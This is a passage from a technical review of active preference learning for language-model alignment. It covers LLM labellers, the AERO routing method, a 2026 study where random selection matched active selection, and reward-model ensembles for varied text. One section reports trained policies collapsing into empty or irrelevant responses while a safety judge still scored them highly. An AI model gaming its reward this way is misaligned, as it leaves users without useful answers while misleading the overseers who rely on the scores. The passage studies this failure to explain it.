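It is unclear whether this requires any measure of uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues don't report a comparison with the obvious baseline, a rule that pairs the answers with the highest and lowest mean scores and ignores the spread. In the example above, that rule would pick A and D, as double reversed Thompson sampling does 62% of the time. They also didn't vary the number of heads. A single reward model might have been enough, because the backbone had already been trained on Skywork's 26 million comparisons. The one-sixth figure doesn't include those comparisons.

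### A language model as the labeller

Qwen3-235B judges each answer, rating it from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating is an average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so two good answers rarely tie. This worked poorly when the judge reasoned first, because for 88% of prompts it then put all the probability on one digit in every rating.

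The judge's ratings matched human preferences on 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, close to the 65% that Geng and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and within the range of agreement between two human labellers. As in the Gemma experiment, a model trained on the labels can also learn the judge's mistakes. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is also one of the thirty models in the pool, so it rated its own answers and those of several models from the same family.

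Two of the tests don't need a language model as judge, because a program can check the answers. In the five-seed repeats, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 5.7 points on school maths and 2.5 on following instructions. Random choice, which was run once, gained 2.4 and 2.8. Some of the improvement is therefore real on tests that don't use a judge, but the largest gains came on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers.

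The new rules might do even better with human labels, because people should agree more often about a good and a bad answer than about two good ones. Such labels would also be less informative. In the example, the ensemble already gives A a 95% chance of beating D, so a person would usually just confirm the prediction. Geng and colleagues built their best dataset by assuming that the larger model's answer is better. When they had GPT-4o relabel it, GPT-4o agreed with that assumption for 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 with the original labels. A developer who can reliably produce pairs with a clear gap in quality may need very few human labels to train a policy, whichever rule selects the pairs.

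## AERO: deciding which prompts need a label at all

In the Gemini Nano, Gemma and ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, researchers selected which responses to compare but requested a label for every prompt. Singhal and colleagues built AERO (adaptive ensemble-disagreement routing for oracle feedback) to select prompts as well. It sends a prompt to the labeller only if the ensemble members disagree enough about which response is best, and the ensemble labels the rest. AERO used less than half as many labels from the labeller as ordinary online training and did at least as well on the main tests, even though the researchers found that nearly a quarter of the ensemble's labels were wrong.

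### Votes on twenty responses

Each round starts with 128 prompts, and the current policy writes 20 responses to each. The ensemble has 20 small heads on one shared backbone of 0.4 billion parameters. Each member votes for the response it scores highest. If p₁ is the share of votes for the first response, p₂ the share for the second, and so on, then

vote entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀)

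where a response with no votes adds nothing. With ten members, a 10–0 vote gives −1 × log 1 = 0, and a 5–5 vote gives −2 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.693. A 9–1 vote gives 0.325. Splitting the votes among more than two responses can raise the figure above 0.693.

Vote entropy comes from 1990s research on choosing which text people should annotate with parts of speech. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) illustrates it with coins. Each committee member estimates a coin's chance of landing heads and votes for the likelier side. Estimates of 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 all produce the same vote, so the vote entropy is zero. Estimates of 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 split the vote evenly, so the vote entropy is at its maximum.

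The second coin also shows the usual weakness of counting votes, because the votes split even though its four estimates are close together and the mutual information is only 0.005. In the same way, ensemble members can split evenly between two equally good responses from a policy. In AERO's training runs, prompts sent to the labeller had about six times the vote entropy of the others, but the pairs selected from them had only about twice the mutual information.

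### A new cut-off in every batch

AERO sets the cut-off between high and low vote entropy with Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating light from dark areas in images. It tries every possible cut and keeps the one with the largest value of

share of prompts below × share above × (difference between the groups' average entropies)²

Suppose six prompts have votes of 10–0, 10–0, 9–1, 7–3, 6–4 and 5–5. Cutting after the third gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.659 − 0.108)² = 0.076, the highest value of any cut, so the last three prompts go to the labeller. In a batch with four 10–0 votes and two 9–1 votes, the best cut separates the two groups, so the 9–1 prompts go to the labeller, although the 9–1 prompt in the first batch did not.

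The cut-off is therefore relative, so AERO can't detect when a whole batch is easy or needs labels. In practice, the labeller's share of prompts ranged from 19% to 66% over 1,476 batches and tended to be higher when the members disagreed more. AERO sends every prompt to the labeller during the first eight rounds because the votes of untrained heads mean little.

### Choosing the pair and dropping toss-ups

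For a prompt going to the labeller, AERO picks the pair using essentially the same hybrid of Thompson sampling and variance that worked best for Liu and colleagues. For the other prompts, it picks the pair whose average predicted probability is furthest from 0.5 and treats the response with the higher probability as the preferred one.

AERO first removes pairs that the members agree are close to 50/50. It calculates the entropy of each member's prediction, averages the results and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. A prediction's entropy exceeds 0.6 when the predicted probability is between about 0.29 and 0.71. In the first section's example, AERO would drop comparison A, where every member gave 0.5, but keep comparison B, where the members strongly disagreed. If no pairs remain, AERO skips the prompt.

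A member may also predict 0.5 because it hasn't been trained enough, so the filter can wrongly treat a comparison as a toss-up. The filter dropped far more examples just after the eighth round than later, when the heads had been trained on more labels. Some of the comparisons it dropped early were probably worth labelling.

### Why the ensemble doesn't learn from its own labels

The labeller's choices train both the policy, using DPO, and the ensemble, while the ensemble's own labels train only the policy. If the ensemble also trained on its own labels, a mistaken prediction of 0.8 would be pushed towards 1. The members would agree more without having learned anything, and AERO would then send the labeller fewer of the prompts they had got wrong.

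Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found this problem in image classifiers trained on their own predictions. Requiring a minimum number of real labels in every batch helped reduce it. Some methods still train reward models on their own labels despite this risk. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) keeps only the labels the model is confident about. *PerSPL* (2026) also reuses confident labels, but restarts the reward model from random weights before each round, which may stop old mistakes from building up.

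Training the policy on the ensemble's labels is less unusual, because ordinary RLHF trains the policy entirely on a reward model's scores. A wrong label can still harm the policy, but it doesn't directly change the votes used to choose which prompts get a label next.

### How AERO differs from SEA

Liu and colleagues' own system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), already divided the work this way. After the first 1,000 or so prompts, SEA sends a random 70% of the rest to the labeller and has the ensemble label the other 30%, but doesn't train the ensemble on its own labels. On Reddit summaries, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA reached the same win rates as online training on random pairs with between a fifth and a half as many labels.

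AERO chooses prompts by vote entropy instead of at random and adds the toss-up filter. It also labels pairs with the average of all 20 ensemble members, whereas SEA uses one member drawn at random. SEA avoids averaging because it could remove the members' disagreement from the labels the policy trains on. Labels from individual members encourage the policy to write responses that each member might rank first, which gives Thompson sampling better candidates. AERO assumes that the members disagree little on the prompts the ensemble labels, so averaging loses little.

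### Results with fewer labels

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, using prompts from UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model simulated the labeller. They compared AERO with SEA, online DPO and COPO. Online DPO takes two random responses from the current policy and labels every prompt.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces COPO, which instead explores by adding a bonus to DPO for responses unlike those already collected. The bonus is proportional to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the response has occurred before and λ is a small constant. Exact texts rarely recur, so a small network estimates the count. Each time a response enters the data, the network is trained to predict a new random string of +1s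 and −1s for it. The best prediction for a response seen m times is the average of its m strings, and the squared entries of that average have an expected value of 1/m, so the count can be estimated from the network's output. Similar responses share part of their count because the network generalises.

In the original tests, COPO beat online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 26.9% to 22.2% with one model and by 35.5% to 33.2% with another. Singhal and colleagues had to adapt COPO to their setting, using only new responses and training the counting network once, at the start. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

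With the same number of labels, AERO had the highest win rate against the starting model for most of training on both smaller models. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, its win rate reached about 64% with 27,000 labels, slightly ahead of SEA. Its lead was larger on Qwen.

The same Skywork model supplied the labels and judged these win rates, so AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, is the more independent test. The table shows final win rates adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets.

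| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO, adapted | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

For the two smaller models, the figures for COPO, SEA and AERO are averages over three seeds, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.5 points. AERO beats SEA by more than one point on Qwen, but its lead on the smaller Llama is negligible. The better evidence for AERO is that it matched SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels.

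The 8-billion-parameter result comes from a single seed. With the same 18,300 labels, SEA scored 42.1%, 2.3 points below AERO, but AERO had trained for 300 rounds and SEA for only 200. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, no method clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter model. After adjustment for style, AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the untrained model 17.0%, each with an uncertainty of one to two points.

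### What the vote contributes

Most of the ablations used the 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the most important one, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget and did better overall in all three pairs of runs, though that sweep would happen one time in eight even if the vote made no difference. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a related system, which sends uncertain comparisons to a strong language model and leaves the rest to a reward model. That system clearly beat random calls to the strong model at the same cost.

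The other parts of AERO mattered less. Removing the toss-up filter made the results slightly worse late in training, as did labelling with one random member of the ensemble. Adding a rule that sent the ensemble's less confident pairs to the labeller raised the total to about 38,000 labels without improving the policy. AERO set a new vote-entropy cut-off in every batch and labelled 46% of prompts on average. Always labelling the 46% with the highest vote entropy gave almost the same final win rate.

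A much smaller share may be enough. In single runs of 500 rounds, the researchers fixed the labeller's share at different levels:

| Share sent to the labeller | Labels used | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO's cut-off, about 46% (three seeds) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Otsu's method evidently selects more prompts for labeling than this task needs. The table also suggests that much of the saving in labels comes from the extra training that the ensemble's own labels allow. After about 11,000 labels, AERO had completed only 200 rounds, and its win rate was 61% to 62%. The 15% version used slightly fewer labels over 500 rounds, and its win rate was about four points higher. The researchers did not test labeling a random 15% of prompts, so it is unclear how much the vote matters when labels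 are this scarce.

AERO needs fewer labels than online DPO but more computation. On the smaller Llama, each run took about 53 GPU-hours, compared with 22 for online DPO, mainly because the policy wrote ten times as many responses. SEA took about as long as AERO. The extra 31 GPU-hours saved nearly 37,000 labels, which would take people about 3,000 hours at five minutes per label, the figure Gleave and Irving use. If a language model did the labelling, the saving might not justify the extra computation.

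### Confident mistakes go unchecked

Agreement among members can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if every member prefers a wrong answer because it sounds confident, AERO trains the policy to prefer that answer and never sends the comparison to the labeller. SEA would send about 70% of such prompts to the labeller, because it chooses prompts at random.

To measure how often the ensemble was wrong, Singhal and colleagues did a separate run of 100 rounds in which they also showed the labeller the pairs that the ensemble had labelled after the eighth round. The two agreed on 4,876 of 6,381 pairs, or 76.4%. The remaining 23.6% is a high error rate, given that AERO had picked the pair the ensemble was most confident about from as many as 190 for each prompt. Random noise in the labels can't explain it, since the simulated labeller always gives the same pair the same label. At that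 rate, about 7,800 of the 33,000 labels that the ensemble supplied in a full run would be wrong, though the ensemble's accuracy may improve as training continues.

The policy improved anyway, so these mistakes did not outweigh the correct labels. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but if many favour the same feature, such as length or a confident tone, they push the policy towards it. The researchers do not report what the mistakes had in common or how many came from unanimous votes.

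Adding ensemble members would probably not help while they all share a backbone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, where a language model answers a question many times and then trains on its most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The majority is then wrong 65% of the time with three votes and 98% of the time with 101. Extra votes make the result more stable, which makes a wrong majority look more reliable.

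Only outside labels can expose such errors. Sending a random 5% of the ensemble-labelled pairs to the labeller would add only about 1,700 labels to a run that already uses 27,000. Singhal and colleagues collected labels of this kind in their 100-round run but used them only to measure errors, not to train the ensemble.

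## A 2026 test in which random choice matched active selection

AERO and the systems before it mostly beat random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which Oh, Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, reports a case where active selection brought no consistent gain over random choice, even though the policy wrote new responses throughout training. The rule they tested uses no ensemble. It ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, then ranks pairs of responses by the gap in their implicit reward, the score that direct preference optimisation (DPO) derives from the policy itself.

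### Implicit reward

The reinforcement-learning objective from the first section, with its KL penalty weighted by λ, has an exact solution:

best policy(y | x) = reference model(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log[best policy(y | x) / reference model(y | x)] + λ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, dropped that term and called the rest the implicit reward. DPO puts the implicit reward into the usual preference loss and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose λ is 0.2, and training has made response A ten times as likely as before and response B half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.46 and −0.14, so the policy in effect predicts that A has a 65% chance of winning.

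### The rule and its first test

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed labelling the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. These are the pairs on which the policy is most certain, whereas uncertainty sampling picks pairs with predictions near 0.5. The argument for the rule is that DPO makes larger updates when the policy is confidently wrong, because it weights each update by the probability the policy gave to the losing response. If the policy gives response A a 90% chance of winning, the weight is 0.9 if A loses and 0.1 if it wins. Muldrew and colleagues hoped the rule would find these confident errors, which should be common early in training.

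This argument is weaker than it looks, because a pair at 90% has a higher average weight than a pair at 50% only if the policy's favourite loses more than half the time. The pair at 50% has a weight of 0.5 whichever response wins. If the favourite in the 90% pair does win 90% of the time, that pair's average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The rule nevertheless worked in their experiments. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews positively, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the top 128 pairs. The team then retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far. The table gives average win rates over nine seeds, measured against the starting model for film reviews and a human summary for Reddit posts.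 Standard errors were 0.4 to 1.2 points.

| Task and number of labels | Random choice | Largest gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

After the first 128 labels, the rules were indistinguishable, as the formula implies, because the policy and the reference model start out identical and every gap is zero. First ranking prompts by entropy made no consistent difference, and Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the gap alone. Oh and colleagues tested the two-step version.

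### The same rule on newer models

Oh and colleagues trained four policies: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, which used prompts from UltraFeedback. Six judges each served in turn as the simulated labeller. Three were reward models (an old, weak one built on DeBERTa, a strong one from Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety), and three were language models from the GPT-5 family. The judge that supplied the labels also measured the policy's win rate against its starting point. The team separately tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. They ran each setting with three seeds.

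Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. Many of the differences are well within the noise, but the result was clearer with the strong GPT-5 judges, where random choice led in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, it reached win rates of 53% to 58%, while active selection stayed between 49% and 52%, hardly better than no DPO training.

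Given the update weights, one possible explanation is that a modern policy's confident predictions are usually right, so the selected pairs barely change it. Oh and colleagues did not report how often those predictions were wrong, so this is a guess. Melikidze and colleagues' successful rules also favour large predicted gaps, but their predictions came from a reward model already trained on millions of comparisons.

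The experiment could also have missed a reduction in the labels needed early on, because the reported win rates come from the end of training, when its settings imply about 10,000 labels had been used per run. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels. By then, the gap rule's lead had shrunk from six points to two on film reviews but was still growing on Reddit.

Active selection was also slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This difference matters a great deal when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, but it would matter much less with human labellers. Even if a cycle produced only one label, three extra minutes on a graphics processor would probably cost less than the five minutes of a person's time that Gleave and Irving allow for a comparison. The stronger objection is that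 the extra time did not improve the results.

### High win rates from broken policies

Some policies' win rates rose as their responses became useless. In one harmlessness run, Gemma-2B's responses to a sample of 16 prompts averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 300, 15 of the 16 were empty, and from step 500 all of them were. The Beaver judge still gave this policy a win rate above 70%, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful. A Llama policy trained on the DeBERTa judge's labels, when asked what naphthalene does, replied with a remark about an election.

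Active selection appeared to prevent such collapses in some settings, most clearly for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. The table shows the average change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task, judge and policy | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
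| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |

The large standard deviations fit a pattern in which one run in three lost nearly 30 points or more and the others changed little. If a third of all runs collapse, there is a 30% chance that none of three runs will collapse, so each row is weak evidence. On UltraFeedback, runs with active selection collapsed too, once in a setting where random choice had been stable. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but their results support this only for harmlessness.

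### How much of this applies to ensembles

Oh and colleagues suggest two explanations for the null result. The current policy's responses may already be varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well, and a pretrained model may need only light steering, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve. Either explanation would apply to an ensemble as much as to their own rule. But they did not test these explanations by changing how varied the responses were or how much the policy had left to learn. In the Gemma experiment, the policy also generated fresh responses, and the variance rule still did better than online training without it.

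The rule may also have measured the wrong kind of uncertainty, a problem that would not carry over to ensembles. Entropy reflects how many different things the policy might write, so a request for a short story has high entropy however well the policy has learned what readers like. The entropy estimate also adds up over all the words of a response, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank high. Like any single model's prediction, the implicit-reward gap does not show how much evidence supports it.

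The study is therefore good evidence against this rule for small modern policies, but only indirect evidence about disagreement among reward models. Gleave and Irving's null result is more direct evidence on that question because it involved an ensemble. Oh and colleagues list the single selection rule and the 7-billion-parameter limit among their study's limitations.

In *CoAct*, another 2026 experiment, Xu, Parmar and colleagues found gains from selection rules that they credit to Muldrew and colleagues. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B on school maths, competition maths and physics questions. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. Combining entropy with the policy's preference predictions beat random choice in five of six cases. On physics, Llama scored 14.9%, against 9.6% with random choice, and Qwen scored 52.5%, against 44.1%. On school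 maths, where Qwen had started at 88%, it gained one point. This fits the idea that selection helps only when a model has room to improve, but the physics result shows that a capable modern model can still have plenty of room.

However, the two studies may have used different rules. The paper describes its version as favouring pairs on which the policy has low confidence, which is the opposite of choosing the largest gaps. If that description is accurate, the studies do not contradict each other.

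Xu and colleagues also propose a way to find confident mistakes, which AERO leaves unchecked. Their policy answers each question eight times and treats the most common answer as correct. From the questions where the answers mostly agree, the method picks those whose internal features are furthest from those of questions with verified answers, and sends them to the labeller. In Llama's last round, the most common answer was wrong for 83% to 87% of the questions picked this way. The method needs questions with a definite final answer, so it would not transfer easily to summaries or advice.

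### Single models that track their evidence

A single model can represent epistemic uncertainty if it keeps a record of what the labels have pinned down, as the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* does. Zhao and Jun used a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 features and computed a margin of error for the lead of one response over the other. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated lead|

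Suppose one pair has an estimated lead of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a lead of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. The first lead lies between 1 and 5, so the winner is clear despite the wide margin, and the pair scores −1. The second lead lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and its pair scores 0.3, so the rule picks the second pair. The implicit-reward rule would favour the first pair because its gap is larger.

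On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random choice and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. It also tended to lead to better responses in best-of-8 sampling, as scored by two larger reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

Zhao and Jun's second method comes with a guarantee. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, it identifies the likelier winner of every pair in the pool. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

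ρ = the largest value, over all pairs, of v / (true lead)²

where v is the variance of the estimated lead multiplied by the number of labels, under the best possible division of labels among the pairs. They also prove a lower limit for any method with the same guarantee. Leaving out logarithms and fixed constants, the main term exceeds this limit by a factor of at most 1.2 if no true lead is above 2 (an 88% chance of winning), but the factor can be 19 if leads go up to 5.

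The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the features and that no pair is exactly tied. Meeting it can also take many labels for little benefit. Considered alone, a pair with a true lead of 0.1, where 52.5% of people prefer one response, needs about 80 times as many labels as a pair with a lead of 1, yet knowing the winner would hardly improve a policy. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of this method only on artificial data, so the favourable results on real text come from the greedy rule, which has no such general guarantee.

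*ActiveDPO* (2025) decides which candidates to label using each one's gradient with respect to the language model's own weights. It reports better policies than competing methods with the same number of labels. The gradients take a lot of computation and storage, even with the shortcuts the paper proposes.

The most direct comparison between a single model and an ensemble comes from simulated control tasks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık describe PreferenceEKF, which represents changes to a small reward network with 200 numbers. The method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over those numbers and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard way to track a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Sampling from the distribution produces as many reward models as needed without training each one.

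With 60 requested labels per task, PreferenceEKF fitted the simulated labeller's preferences better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times as fast. It still fitted them better when the team drew only five reward models from it. Both methods chose comparisons by mutual information. On a measure that summarises the whole learning curve, this improved the ensemble's score by 0.12 over random choice and PreferenceEKF's by 0.01, which was not statistically significant. With active selection, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random comparisons it would have been about 0.04 ahead of the active ensemble. In these tasks, changing the learning method therefore helped more than choosing comparisons actively.

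Zhou and Bıyık also tried crowdsourced human labels in place of simulated ones. With human labels, none of the five methods they compared, including the ensemble, did better with actively selected comparisons than with random ones. They attribute this to the labellers having different preferences, which their filter cannot represent because it assumes a single set of preferences.

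## Using an ensemble to obtain more varied text

In most experiments with reward-model ensembles, the goal has been to use fewer labels. An ensemble might also help make text more varied, since a policy trained with RLHF often gives much the same answer every time. Someone who asks for ten opening lines for a story wants ten different lines, but a policy trained to maximise one score tends to repeat its highest-scoring line. If the reward models in an ensemble score different lines highest, a developer could use those differences to vary the text.

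### Draws, bonuses and penalties

In this invented example, three members score three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus half the deviation | Mean minus half the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5, 1, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 1, 5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

A system that returns the response with the highest mean score always returns A. If it instead picks a member at random each time and returns the response that member scores highest, it returns A, B and C equally often. Adding a bonus for disagreement between members ranks B and C above A, while a penalty for disagreement increases A's lead.

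The bonus changes which response wins, but it doesn't necessarily produce variety. B and C tie here only because the numbers are symmetrical. If every member scored B half a point higher, the system would always return B.

A policy trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response. If the reference model writes each response a third of the time and λ is 1, the exact solution behind DPO gives these shares:

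| Reward | A | B | C | Chance that two responses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45% | 27% | 27% | 65% |
| Mean plus half the deviation | 25% | 37% | 37% | 66% |
| Mean minus half the deviation | 67% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

The bonus moves the policy towards the disputed responses but leaves the overall variety almost unchanged. The penalty reduces it.

Random draws can also fail to add variety. If a randomly drawn member scores each response during reinforcement learning, the rewards average out to the ensemble mean, so the policy learns roughly what it would have learned from that mean. The draw adds variety only if the drawn member is used to select the response the system returns, as in best-of-N sampling, or if each member has its own policy. Double Thompson sampling uses members to select responses this way, but the Gemini Nano experiment used it to pick pairs for labelling.

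*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that varied behaviour is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. In the example, suppose a user sees two responses and takes the better one. Offering A twice gives a reward of 3. Offering B and C gives 5 if member 1 or member 2 is right and 1.5 if member 3 is right. The average is 3.8, even though B and C each have a lower mean reward than A.

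### What "inclusive" means

Another reason to want varied text is that people disagree. Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, call a model agglomerative if it answers each prompt with the one response that would suit a typical person, and inclusive if its responses reflect the range of preferences in the population. If two-thirds of people would choose answer 1 and a third would choose answer 2, a fully inclusive model gives answer 1 two-thirds of the time.

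Judging models by win rate discourages varied output. In that example, a model that always gives answer 1 has a win rate of 56% against the fully inclusive model, counting identical answers as half a win. Arumugam and colleagues prove that for any model there is another that gives one fixed answer per prompt and has at least as many expected wins. The Gemini Nano and Gemma experiments both measured success by win rate, so they gave no credit for variety.

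Arumugam and colleagues propose an inclusive score instead. For each comparison, it is

log [P(chosen) / (P(chosen) + P(rejected))]

where P is the probability that the model itself gives to each response. When people compare answers 1 and 2, the fully inclusive model averages −0.64, while a model that gives answer 1 99% of the time averages −1.54.

Their two examples of useful variety correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty. An amateur writer might ask for a few dozen versions of an article and keep a favourite. The prompt doesn't reveal the writer's taste, so training on more labels wouldn't remove this uncertainty. A doctor might enter symptoms unlike any in the training data, and a range of diagnoses would then reflect uncertainty due to missing data. Disagreement among ensemble members is meant to capture only this second kind, so the variety that suits different tastes has to come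 from another source.

### An ensemble of tiny language models

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* turns the idea into a training method called inclusive learning from human feedback (ILHF). It has no separate reward model. The logarithm of the probability that the language model π gives to a response serves as the reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

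p(y preferred to y′) = π(y | x) / [π(y | x) + π(y′ | x)]

Training fits these probabilities to the labels. If two-thirds of labellers prefer y, the model learns to write y twice as often as y′.

The first experiment had one prompt and two possible responses. The pretrained model gave the more popular response 77% of the time, whereas the correct share was 67%. ILHF learned the correct share, but REINFORCE with a KL penalty did not at any penalty strength tested. With a weak penalty it almost always gave the popular response, and with a strong one it stayed near 77%. In the exact solution, the trained policy favours the popular response by a ratio of (0.77/0.23) × 2^(1/λ), where λ is the penalty strength. This is always above 3.3, so no penalty strength can produce the correct ratio of 2. The failure depends on the starting point, since a λ of 1 would give exactly the correct ratio if the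 pretrained model gave both responses equally often.

The second experiment introduced an ensemble. It used an artificial language with two symbols, in which every prompt and response was 64 symbols long. A small recurrent network defined ideal text, and simulated labellers tended to prefer the response that this network was more likely to generate. The models had first learned from a slightly altered version of the network, whose output stood in for flawed text from the web.

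Each ensemble member is a tiny language model that writes responses itself. In the algorithm as printed, the members share most of their network and differ only in ten output weights, which start as random variations on the pretrained values. Randomly reweighting the labels and pulling each member towards its starting weights keep the members different.

For each prompt, the program picks one member at random to generate both responses, then trains every member on the resulting label. The two responses differ only because the member samples its tokens at random, so picking a random member adds variety between prompts but not between the two responses to the same prompt.

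The team trained for 100 rounds of 64 labels, with 20 random seeds, and measured the KL divergence between the ideal distribution of responses and the model's own. The divergence fell towards zero for ILHF both with and without an ensemble. The REINFORCE models moved away from the ideal distribution, even though they received the true reward. The ensemble learned faster than the single ILHF model, and adding members helped, with diminishing returns. On a normalised inclusive score where 1 is a tie, ensembles of 10 to 50 members scored between 1.03 and 1.05 against the single model, with no clear trend by size.

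The training objective therefore made the models inclusive, and the ensemble only sped this up. The KL divergence also measures accuracy rather than variety itself, since a model that varied too much would score badly too.

In *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), three of the method's four creators later argued that inclusive learning and other RLHF methods assume that adding a third option never changes how people choose between the first two, and that human preferences for text violate this assumption. Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of people want a plain "yes", a third want an explanation, and there are 1,000 ways to word the explanation. "Yes" wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each wording, so inclusive learning makes it twice as likely as any one of them. But the 1,000 wordings together are 500 times as likely as "yes", so the model gives the minority's preferred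 answer 99.8% of the time. The simulated labellers in the 2023 experiment made choices that fit the assumption, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

### Thomas: a new reward model in every round

In the workshop paper *Thomas*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied random draws to reward models. In each round, their method trains one reward model from new random weights and treats it as a draw from all the reward functions that fit the data. It then trains the policy to score well with that model, and the user chooses among the policy's new responses. The reward therefore differs slightly from round to round. But if each round changes the policy only a little, these differences may largely average out.

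Truong and colleagues use an ordinary ensemble only in an alternative version of the method, which trains the policy on the average of four reward models, and they report that it made the policy less stable. Their tests used artificial strings of up to 50 symbols and measured only how well the responses scored. They say the method preserves diversity, but they did not measure diversity. They also had the policy choose some symbols at random, starting at 10%, so any variety would not have come from the reward models alone.

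### Bonuses for disagreement

The clearest test of a disagreement bonus comes from robotics. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer. The reward at each step was

mean of the members' scores + β · standard deviation of the members' scores

The ensemble had three reward models with scores between −1 and 1. The weight β started at 0.05 and shrank exponentially, so the bonus was never more than about 0.06. The bonus rewarded the robot for trying movements that the models disagreed about, which made the clips sent for labelling more informative. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels.

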